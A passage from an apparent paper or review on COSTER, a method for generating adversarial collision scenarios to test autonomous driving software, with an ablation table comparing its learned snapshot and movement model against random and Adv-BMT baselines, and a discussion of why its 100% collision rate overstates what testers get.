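| Collision snapshot | Model for the movement | Adversary leaves the road | Spread of contact points | Difference from recorded accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COSTER | COSTER | 10.2% | 86° | 0.098 |
| COSTER | Adv-BMT | 19.4% | 84° | 0.286 |
| Random | COSTER | 51.8% | 32° | 0.115 |
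| Random | Adv-BMT | 62.3% | 30° | 0.302 |

The two stages improve different things. Without the learned snapshot, half of the adversaries leave the road and the collisions become much more alike. Removing COSTER's movement model mainly makes acceleration less realistic.

COSTER's collision rate is 100% only because the method puts the two vehicles in contact before it generates anything else. That collision is with the car in the recording, and a driving system that brakes a second earlier may be somewhere else at the chosen moment. The new vehicle cannot adjust because its whole path is fixed, so a tester still has to run each scenario to find out whether the software fails. Switching the vehicle to reactive manoeuvres just before contact, as SEAL does, might keep more of the collisions, but Kim and Choi did not test this.
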